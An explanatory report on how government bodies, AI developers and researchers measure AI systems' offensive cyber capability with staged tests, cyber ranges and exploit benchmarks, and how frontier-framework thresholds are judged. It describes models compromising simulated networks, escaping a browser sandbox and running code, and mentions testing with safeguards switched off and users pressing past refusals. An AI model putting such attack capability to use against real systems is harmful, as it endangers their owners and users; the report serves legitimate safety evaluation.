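# Measuring the growth of AI cyber attack capability with staged tests, and judging when a threshold has been crossed

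## What staged cyber tests measure

In a staged cyber test, an AI system attacks a practice target while testers record how far it gets and whether it succeeds. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers use these tests to track offensive cyber capability, meaning what an AI system can do towards breaking into, taking over or damaging computer systems. Most targets are purpose-built puzzles or simulated networks, and their designers divide the work into successive steps or levels of difficulty.

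Staged tests follow the stages of an attack. Lockheed Martin, the American defence company, describes an attack as a chain of seven stages, in which an attacker studies the target, prepares a means of attack, delivers it, exploits a weakness, installs a lasting presence, controls that presence remotely, and finally does what the attack was for, such as stealing data. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) applied this chain to AI testing at Google DeepMind. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses four stages, ending with writing a report, because it is based on the work of professionals whom companies hire to test their defences. The exact number of stages matters less than how they depend on each other. Each stage needs the one before it, so a failure at any stage ends the attack.

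A pass-or-fail test of the whole chain of steps gives a score of zero until a model can complete every step. Suppose that in an invented ten-step task, Model A gets stuck on the third step every time, while Model B completes eight steps and gets stuck on the ninth. A pass-or-fail test gives both models zero, while a count of completed steps gives them two and eight. If the next version of Model B also completes the last two steps, its pass-or-fail score rises from 0% to 100%, although it has gained only two steps.

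The same point applies to models that succeed only some of the time. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each of the ten steps, whatever happened on the others. With a 50% chance per step, it finishes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it finishes about 11% of the time, at 90% about 35%, and at 95% about 60%. The whole-task success rate barely moves through most of the improvement, then climbs steeply. Real steps vary in difficulty and affect one another, so no actual test follows this curve exactly, but its shape is a good reason to be careful with headlines about sudden leaps.

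In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which includes results from a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. A pass-or-fail test would have given it the same score as a model that could not complete the first step. The newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of its 10 attempts. These figures imply that its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

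### The parts of a test

A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a self-contained security puzzle. The designers hide a string of text, the flag, on a vulnerable machine, and the model solves the task by finding it. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's methods, Ghanem (2025) said CTFs are appealing because a computer can grade the answer by comparing two strings. But Ghanem described the result as "very kind of binary", a drawback that led AISI to add checkpoints along the way.

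A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must link many steps to reach a goal. According to Ghanem, a typical CTF consists of a handful of machines that can all communicate with one another, while a range has separate zones, and something the model learns in one may be useful only in another. Ghanem also said that the goal in a range can be an effect, such as getting data out of the network, whereas a CTF requires only finding a string.

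In a staged task, a step is one checkable action, and a milestone is a named point that marks the end of a group of steps. AISI's 32-step range has nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). A run is one attempt by one model at one task. A model can behave differently from run to run, so testers repeat the task and report the end-to-end success rate, the share of runs in which the model completes every stage. Mythos Preview's rate in April was 30%.

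A language model only produces text on its own, so testers surround it with a scaffold, software that lets it use tools and keep working over many turns. They also set a token budget, the most text the model may read and write in one run, counted in tokens (short pieces of words). Both can change a model's score, so a published score reflects the model, scaffold and budget together. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a case in which a better scaffold raised one model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular found that larger budgets led to higher success rates.

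A model's name may not identify exactly which version was tested, because developers save many versions, or checkpoints, of the same model. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reported that this checkpoint finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance. The better evidence of improvement is that the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, which the earlier one had failed to finish.

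### From questions to networks

In 2023, when AISI was designing its first tests, evaluators mostly relied on graded questions and answers. These are cheap to run, but *CyberCertBench* (2026) notes that the best models now score so close to full marks on many of them that the tests no longer separate one model from another. Knowing about attacks is also different from carrying them out. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon's testers found that the model clearly beat its predecessor on security questions but was no better at executing attacks. AISI moved early to CTFs, which require models to act and can still be graded automatically. Academic benchmarks took a similar path, which *SecRespond* (2026) traces from multiple-choice questions to CTFs and then to real software. The best models then began to approach full marks on CTFs too. On Cybench, a widely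 used public set, the best scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. CTFs also didn't test whether models could link one step to the next, so testers built ranges to measure that. Models often failed at it. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes.

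Early ranges made things easier for the attacker. AISI's started the model inside the network, had no active defenders, imposed no penalty for setting off alarms, and included a route to success that the designers had planted. Finishing one showed that a model could take over a small, weakly defended system, but AISI said it could not tell whether the same model would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted route. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), AISI reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

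Both models finish the range every time, so counting steps cannot rank them, but they still differ in speed and cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

### Who publishes the results

AISI has tested AI systems since November 2023, often in a short window before their release. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. The two worked together on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a Chinese model. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also run their own tests and publish the results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model.

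Irregular runs short challenges that each test one skill, end-to-end scenarios, and a suite that uses real software and hardware. It keeps much of this material private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reported that the average success rate on its scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Several developers quote results on those scenarios in their own documents, so the same Irregular test can appear under different companies' names.

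The research non-profit METR is best known for measuring AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, mainly in software. Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, extended that method to cyber attack tasks with the help of ten security professionals, according to its founder, Sean Peters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, mostly combines other groups' results. For *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), it merged about fifteen benchmarks into one index, taking many scores from developers' system cards and reading others off published charts. The index is useful for comparing models, but it cannot be used to independently confirm the scores that went into it.

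Outside testers also depend on the companies for access. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the report.

### Capability, thresholds and trends

Reports on these tests often conflate three questions that need separate answers: how capable a model is, whether it has crossed a threshold set in advance, and whether its capability has grown faster than the trend in earlier models.

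The invented ten-step task can show this. Suppose a developer has promised to act once a model averages eight steps, and suppose a curve fitted to earlier models predicts the average for any given date. To turn capability into a yes-or-no matter, ask whether the model ever finishes the task. Three more invented models, tested at different dates with ten runs each, might give these results:

| Model | What happened in ten runs | Average steps | Trend predicted | Ever finishes? | Over the line? | Ahead of trend? |
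|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Finished three times, stopped after step 4 seven times | 5.8 | 6.0 | Yes | No | No |
| D | Stopped after step 8 eight times, after step 9 twice | 8.2 | 8.3 | No | Yes | No |
| E | Stopped after step 5 every time | 5.0 | 2.0 | No | No | Yes |

Model C can carry out the whole attack, but it fails early so often that its average stays below the threshold. Model E's result is the most surprising, though it is still far from completing any attack. Model D has crossed the threshold, so its developer has to act, but the pace of progress has not changed unusually. Its result is probably the easiest to misread, because the news may sound like a breakthrough. If models keep improving at a steady rate, one of them will eventually cross any fixed threshold within their reach.

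Published results show similar splits. METR found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max more capable than its predecessor, judged the risk low, and called the improvement "on-trend". METR was assessing automated AI research and models copying themselves, not cyber attacks, but the same reasoning applies. Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead of the trend in cyber capability, but OpenAI rated even the later GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below "Critical", the top level in its safety framework. Irregular's late-2025 results resemble the case of Model E. Success on its hardest single-skill challenges rose from near zero to roughly 60% within months, while the same generation of models still needed people to set goals and correct errors in anything resembling a full intrusion.

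For GPT-6 Astra, the answer to two of the three questions is clearly yes. The model solved Zero Energy in every completed run, and OpenAI states in its system card that it meets the Critical threshold. The answer to the third question, about the trend, is less clear. AISI described the Zero Energy results as evidence of "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026", but progress was already rapid before then. In February AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks that the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that trend had simply continued, task length would have grown almost threefold between April and November.

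## Deciding in advance what counts as a dangerous level

OpenAI could say that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level because the company had defined "Critical" more than a year earlier. Critical is a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act. AI companies publish their thresholds, and the safeguards each one calls for, in documents called frontier AI frameworks. They define the thresholds in words, but tests mostly produce numbers, so someone has to argue whether the results meet the definition.

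### The current wording

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model at this level.

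OpenAI rates a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks that use flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity level, in many well-protected critical systems in the real world, without human intervention. The second is that, given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI must rule out both before giving a model a lower rating. Critical models need safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI's rule is to halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

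This wording dates from April 2025, when OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. OpenAI promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the revision as a rewrite. But OpenAI was still using the same two conditions on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* (2026) placed Astra at Critical.

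OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. Of its three cyber tiers, the top one matches Critical almost word for word, and the middle one resembles High but specifies that the model helps "small organizations". The two documents set very different thresholds for severe harm. In the *Preparedness Framework*, it means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

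Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single critical capability level for cyber. A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the improvement people get from using AI, which Google measures against a world without generative AI. The current version, from 17 April 2026, added a lower set of "tracked" levels for some other risks but not for cyber, where the wording is the same as in January.

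Google also tries to respond before a model reaches the critical level. It runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds. Crossing one means that the model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. After an alert, Google examines how close the model is and draws up a response plan. If the model still seems far from the critical level, the plan may include a new alert threshold.

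Anthropic's main safety policy no longer has a threshold for cyber attacks. In January 2026 the threshold was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and one for automated research.

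Anthropic now handles cyber risk under a separate compliance framework, where it rates its models' capabilities by tier. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic, 2026) likewise reports cyber tests separately from those run under the main policy. Anthropic still treats the risk as serious, and its *Policy on the AI Exponential* names cyber as one of four catastrophic risks that regulation should address. Even without a cyber threshold in the main policy, the company kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its increased capabilities, and gave a limited set of partners access for defensive work.

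### Help for attackers, or attacks without them

The Frontier Model Forum found that most of these thresholds are variations on two scenarios. In one, a model helps people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks. In the other, an AI system carries out a whole attack without human intervention. A model can be dangerous in one way and not the other. A model that explains every step clearly but loses track of long tasks might help thousands of novices while failing every test that it has to finish alone. An autonomous system that only an expert can set up might pass those tests but be little help to novices.

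The Forum's list of company thresholds, accurate as of January 2026, illustrates how many combinations are possible. The table shows some of them alongside the current OpenAI and Google levels.

| Threshold | Who carries out the attack | What someone would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not specified, though both examples involve automation | The model removes limits on the scale of attacks |
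| OpenAI, Critical | The model | It builds zero-day exploits for many well-protected systems, or plans and completes new kinds of attack |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | People using the model | Expected harm rises, at severe scale |
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person using the model | The person can find valuable new flaws and automate their use, beyond what other public tools allow |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | The model | It takes over a company-sized network protected to best-practice standards |
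| Microsoft, Critical | A low-skilled person, or a well-resourced expert, using the model | The novice can find and exploit major flaws, or the expert can carry out new strategies against well-protected targets |

The thresholds also differ in whether they describe an ability or its effect on the world. Testers can examine an ability by giving a model a task, but expected harm also depends on factors such as how many people would misuse the model and how well their targets defend themselves. Google's level could therefore become harder to reach if defences improved, even with no change in the model. Google gives the potential for automated defence and social adaptation as a reason not to recommend even tighter security for models that reach its cyber level. The Forum classes Google's level as a capability threshold, but a test of the model alone can't establish that it has been crossed.

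A commentary titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the wording of OpenAI's High level vague. It also objects that the level requires automation, when AI might greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates their work. The objection about automation is partly fair, because OpenAI named no other way to reach High, though its phrase "including by automating" leaves room for others.

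Some important words have no agreed meaning. Depending on the company, a threshold may require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must judge for themselves how much that is. The Forum also found little agreement on what security "best practice" means, although several thresholds depend on how well protected the target is.

### Ruling a level in and ruling it out

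Suppose a threshold requires a model to break into a well-defended company network, but the testers have only a small practice network with no defenders. A model that fails on the practice network would almost certainly fail against the company, so its failure is good evidence that it is below the threshold. A model that succeeds might still fail against the company, so its success doesn't settle whether it has reached the threshold. If the practice network were instead harder to break into than the company's, success would be strong evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but failure would be only weak evidence that it hadn't.

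A failed test rules out a level only if the test was easier than the real threat and the testers got the most out of the model. A model may fail because it refused to try, ran out of budget or had poor tools, all of which a determined attacker could fix. OpenAI therefore says it tests with the most capable settings, the best available scaffold and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it planned to release a model's weights, it would also consider extra training, since attackers could do the same. It still treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because scaffolds and methods keep improving.

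In principle, a developer could allow for such improvements with a safety margin. Anthropic used to require a sixfold buffer but replaced it in 2024 with more general requirements, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set the buffer's size precisely. Saying that a model is below a threshold is therefore partly a forecast of what people will manage to do with it later.

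A test can show that a model has reached a level only if it is as hard as the threshold in every respect the wording mentions. For Critical, these include the strength of the defences, the novelty of the attack and the absence of human help. Even a perfect score on AISI's early, undefended cyber ranges could not have shown that a model had reached Critical. The newer Zero Energy range comes closer, but it is a single simulated network.

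For Astra, OpenAI combined benchmark scores with expert-led tests, in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits. These exploits are much more direct evidence for the first Critical condition than a CTF score would be. But the condition requires "many" systems, so OpenAI still had to infer a wider ability from a few targets.

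Once a model passes the easy tests, they can no longer show that it is below the threshold. There may also be no test hard enough to show that it is above, which leaves the developer unable to rule the level in or out. OpenAI was in this position with Astra on 7 August, when it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical. The company tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter requirements. It did not declare that Astra had reached the level until 25 days later.

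A developer has good reason to act before it is sure that a model is Critical. Suppose that safeguards and delay would cause a loss of 1 unit, and that releasing a Critical model without them would cause a loss of 50. The precaution is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 2%. Nobody knows the real figures, but when the possible harm is far greater than the loss from waiting, demanding proof first is a bad policy. Another reason to act early is that safeguards take time to build. By late 2025 OpenAI was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels", according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

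OpenAI says that, as a precaution, it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence of this but could not rule it out. An announcement made on this basis may show only that the tests had become too easy, so it should not count as a measured crossing. A series of such announcements can't establish how fast capability is growing.

### Why a score is never the threshold

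Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI still did not treat any model as High in cyber until February 2026. This was consistent with its definition of High, which does not include a capture-the-flag score.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are levels of performance on automated tests that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical capability. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it has not reached High or Critical. If the evidence is unclear, the group can ask for a "deep dive", such as attack exercises by human experts or tests by outsiders. The group bases its recommendation on all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

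Anthropic used to specify tests in advance, but stopped in 2024. It argued that fixed tests might miss new risks or raise alarms too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. It still says it can't specify precisely in advance which tests it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Other companies face the same difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum advises its members to combine several tests with other sources of evidence, but says it is still unclear which combination is enough.

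There is a strong case for flexibility when a benchmark can go out of date within months, but flexibility makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. If a company chooses the decisive evidence after seeing the results, a reader can't tell whether it would have accepted the opposite result. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticizes Google's reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability. A company can answer part of this objection by publishing its indicative thresholds before testing, even if it keeps the right to overrule them with reasons.

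### Testing people as well as models

Tests of a model working alone can't directly measure how much it helps a person. Researchers measure this with human uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others attempt it without. AISI commissioned one from RAND, an American non-profit research institution. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised trial, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants. Half had access to AI tools. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

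The participants attempted three complete attack chains. Almost nobody finished the harder ones, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started more than finish. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. The speed comparison needs particular care because it leaves out everyone who failed, and AI may have changed who finished.

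Most of the estimates for completing whole attacks were not statistically significant, but AI may still have helped. Even if all 157 people had attempted the same chain, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves could have been up to about 16 percentage points. The novices were only part of the sample, so chance could plausibly explain an 18-point gain, but the true gain could also have been larger.

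The trial also left the models' safeguards on. Half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. This setup is realistic for studying what ordinary users could get from the products of the time, but it is a poor way to rule out that the models had crossed a capability threshold, because someone who got past the safeguards might have received more help.

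In a RAND follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The human participants had worked for up to eight hours with 2025 chatbots. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process got stuck.

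The second study had no control group, and it both used newer models and let them act autonomously. It therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from the agent software. In at least one attempt, a model also benefited from progress that a different model had left behind on the target system. Still, the result makes it hard to distinguish help from autonomy on these challenges, because if an agent can complete the whole attack after a simple request, a novice who can install it has most of the same ability.

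That conclusion applies to vulnerable systems that nobody is defending. Sperisen and colleagues caution that AI may also strengthen defenders, and call for tests in which active defenders can detect and counter the attack. By the time the human trial appeared on 28 May 2026, a publicly available system had already made its main result out of date. A threshold that depends on uplift needs evidence from human studies, which may take longer than the time between model releases.

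### From scores to harm

A risk model connects test results to danger more explicitly. It divides an attack into steps, estimates the chance of success at each one with and without AI, and combines these with estimates of how many attacks people would attempt and how much damage each success would do. The Frontier Model Forum recommends most of what such a model needs. It says developers should state their assumptions about attackers, set out the stages of an attack, and find the bottlenecks where AI help would matter most. It also suggests that they consider linking the feasibility of each threat to benchmark results.

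An invented attack with four steps shows why the bottleneck matters. The steps have success rates of 90%, 20%, 50% and 80%, each given that the earlier steps succeeded, so the whole attack works 7.2% of the time. If AI makes the first step certain, that rises only to 8%. If AI instead raises the second step from 20% to 60%, it triples to 21.6%. If AI also leads twice as many people to try, the expected number of successful attacks is six times as high as before. The same rise in a model's average score across the four skills could therefore have very different effects on harm, depending on which skills improved.

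The weak point is converting a benchmark score into a probability. A model that solves 60% of the puzzles testing a skill does not have a 60% chance of success at the matching step of a real attack, because real systems differ from the puzzles and may have people watching them. Experts have to estimate that chance from the score. The benchmark task can also be very different from an attack. The Forum's own example of a benchmark for this purpose, SWE-bench Verified, tests whether models can fix faults in ordinary software. Test scores also don't measure how many people would attempt an attack.

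OpenAI says that it estimates the probability and severity of cyber harm, and that its tiers incorporate risk estimates. However, the published tiers contain only descriptions and examples, without probabilities. Readers can compare a model's test results with those descriptions, but can't calculate from them how much a higher score adds to the risk.

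## Choosing tasks that show partial progress

To test a model against a threshold, evaluators must first turn the threshold's wording into tasks, and their choice of tasks determines which kinds of progress a score can reveal. They can show partial progress by setting many separate tasks of rising difficulty, or by setting a long task and recording how far the model gets. Published benchmarks use both methods, and each method leaves something out.

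### Grading tasks by human experience

AISI's "narrow suite" is a collection of 96 short tasks in four levels. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the levels by the experience a person would typically need. The easiest level, "technical non-expert", suits someone like a data analyst who knows computers but not security. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years of cybersecurity work, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. The suite's tasks test skills such as finding flaws, breaking weak encryption and working out what a program does without its source code.

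The suite changes over time. In April 2026 it had 95 tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. To compare models from different periods, AISI uses a 70-task subset with 18 non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert tasks.

Partial progress shows up as success at one difficulty level before the next. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level. Readers need the results for each level because the overall average can hide the expert score, which matters most. A model that solved every task in the subset except the expert ones would still score 89%. The expert score is also coarse, since each of the eight tasks is worth 12.5 percentage points, and AISI's success rate gives no credit for completing part of a task.

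Years of experience are also a loose scale. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described apprentice tasks as needing less than one year of experience, while the July 2026 post says one to three, so "apprentice level" may mean slightly different things in the two AISI publications.

AISI also rates each task by how long it would take a human expert. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. In May 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed all six on every attempt, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done so on five. This is a ceiling effect, the loss of information when models solve nearly everything in a test. The suite can still track weaker models, but it can no longer show how far ahead the best ones are.

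### Breaking a puzzle into questions

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, tried to show progress within a task. They took 40 CTF tasks from four professional-level competitions and wrote a series of questions for each task, such as which file contains the flaw. The last question asks for the flag. The model works through the questions in order, with a limited number of turns and one answer for each.

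This produces three scores. Unguided performance measures whether the model finds the flag without seeing the questions. Subtask-guided performance measures whether it finds the flag after working through them. Subtask performance is the fraction of questions it answers correctly. In the paper's worked example, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered four of five questions correctly, including the last, so it scored 1 for subtask-guided performance and 0.8 for subtask performance.

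A weakness in the design is that the questions can help the model. In the same example, GPT-4o's one wrong answer was to a question asking which file contained a flaw, and the next question named that file. A model can therefore earn credit for late steps that it would never have reached alone. Only the unguided score measures what the model does by itself, and that score is pass-or-fail.

Cybench's measure of difficulty has lasted better. Zhang and colleagues recorded how long the first human team took to solve each task in competition, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without guidance, the models of 2024 succeeded in most of their attempts at tasks that had taken the first team up to 11 minutes, and solved none that had taken longer. Because these are the fastest teams' times, an ordinary professional would usually need longer.

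Cybench is now mostly of historical interest, because the best score in November 2025 was 82%, which left room to improve by only about seven tasks.

### Linking steps across a network

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step cyber range, has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network). The model has to progress from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI records the average number of steps completed as the model uses more tokens.

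A range can reveal a weakness that short tasks miss. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run its parameters), matched Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of the narrow suite. On the range The Last Ones, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as the older Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the best closed models on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the range. AISI can't tell from the step counts alone whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going.

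Because the steps come in a fixed order, a model that gets stuck early isn't tested on the later ones. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. When the earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed to finish it, AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range. The newer checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

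Good ranges are scarce because they are hard to build. Ghanem suggested that the people with the right skills are mostly busy defending real networks. He also said that it is difficult to give automatically generated ranges a coherent story, where, for example, a document on one machine contains a useful clue about another. As of May 2026 AISI had only two ranges, so its findings about long attacks rested on two simulated organisations.

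### Testing stages separately

AgentCyberRange avoids some of the problem of early failure by splitting an attack into two separately scored tracks. In the first, models look for ways to exploit 15 real web applications. These contain 110 flaws, of which 18 were previously undisclosed, 56 already public, and 36 added by the researchers. In the second, models try to spread through eight simulated company networks with 156 machines in total. The separation isn't complete, because a model in the second track usually has to break into an entry machine before it can go further.

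Liu and colleagues tested models on both tracks with three levels of help. At the lowest level, the model receives only the address of its target. The middle level adds the locations of the flaws in the web track and a map of the network in the network track. The highest level adds the type of each web flaw and specific weaknesses in the network. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, succeeded on 16.1% of web tasks and 31.7% of network tasks at the lowest level. More concrete hints raised those figures to 33.0% and 46.3%.

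Comparing the levels can suggest what was holding a model back. In the web track, telling models where to look raised success by up to 22 percentage points, and adding the type of flaw helped less, so the main obstacle was finding the flaws. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the start page but only 11% of those six away, which fits this explanation. In the network track, a map was little use to several models. They still had to work out which machine to attack and how to get from there to the next.

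Multiplying the two scores would give a misleading estimate of how often a model could complete a whole attack, because the web score is the share of all flaws that the model exploits, and a real attacker may need only one. A model that succeeds at each stage separately may also still be unable to connect them. In one case, models took over a company wiki but didn't search it systematically for the passwords that would have let them into the next system.

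AgentCyberRange leaves out several common routes into organisations, including phishing and attacks on cloud accounts, and it stops each attempt after two hours. Liu and colleagues compare its 266 "instances" with the 32 steps of The Last Ones, but that total combines 110 web flaws with 156 machines, and 113 of those machines are decoys that play no part in the planned attack.

### Measuring how far an exploit gets

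*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) examines a single stage, turning a known flaw into a working exploit. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, then tries to earn up to 16 capability flags. The flags fall into five tiers, of which Tier 1 is the hardest.

| Tier | Flags | What the model has demonstrated |
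|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Its input reaches the flawed code |
| 4 | 3 | Its input triggers the flaw, for example by causing a crash |
| 3 | 4 | It can manipulate V8's memory in a controlled way, but only within a protected area called the sandbox |
| 2 | 5 | It can locate, read or change memory outside the sandbox |
| 1 | 2 | It can redirect the program and then run code of its own choosing |

A program awards every flag, without human judgment or another AI model. For many of the harder flags, it hides a random value and checks whether the model's exploit can retrieve it. The value changes each time, so a model can't pass just by claiming that its exploit works. A model keeps any flag it earns, even if its later submissions fail the same check. Several flags in the middle tiers may therefore come from separate pieces of work, and only the top flag proves that the model could run its own code.

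The eight publicly available models routinely reached the flawed code and caused crashes, but got little further. Of these, only GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox, and for just one flaw. Mythos Preview earned the top flag on 18 of the 41 flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own account of these tests, adds that only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress within the sandbox, an improvement that a pass-or-fail test would have missed.

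Cheng and colleagues also describe ExploitGym, which scores each attempt as a success or failure but covers 898 flaws in a much wider range of software. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15 of them and Mythos Preview on 157. A pass-or-fail benchmark can therefore also show progress if it has enough tasks of varied difficulty, although it can't show where the failed attempts stopped. The two benchmarks' scores aren't directly comparable, partly because ExploitGym's standard setup switches off security protections that ExploitBench leaves on.

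ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find a flaw, because the patch points to it. It also covers only one piece of software. Capturing even the top flag falls well short of taking over a computer, and Cheng and colleagues compare capturing that flag to controlling a single browser tab.

### Attacking real systems

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* (2026) has no planned route. Its targets are real phones, databases and other current products, and each challenge sets a fixed goal, such as reading a protected file. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the model where to look. Some challenges use older software with a known flaw, and Irregular labels those separately because they don't test whether a model can discover new flaws.

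Without a planned route, Irregular has no steps to count, so it leaves markers in places that a model should not be able to reach. For instance, it installed an app with a distinctive name on one phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone, so if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past a security boundary. Experts also review the attempts and give separate credit for achievements such as finding a real flaw without reaching the goal.

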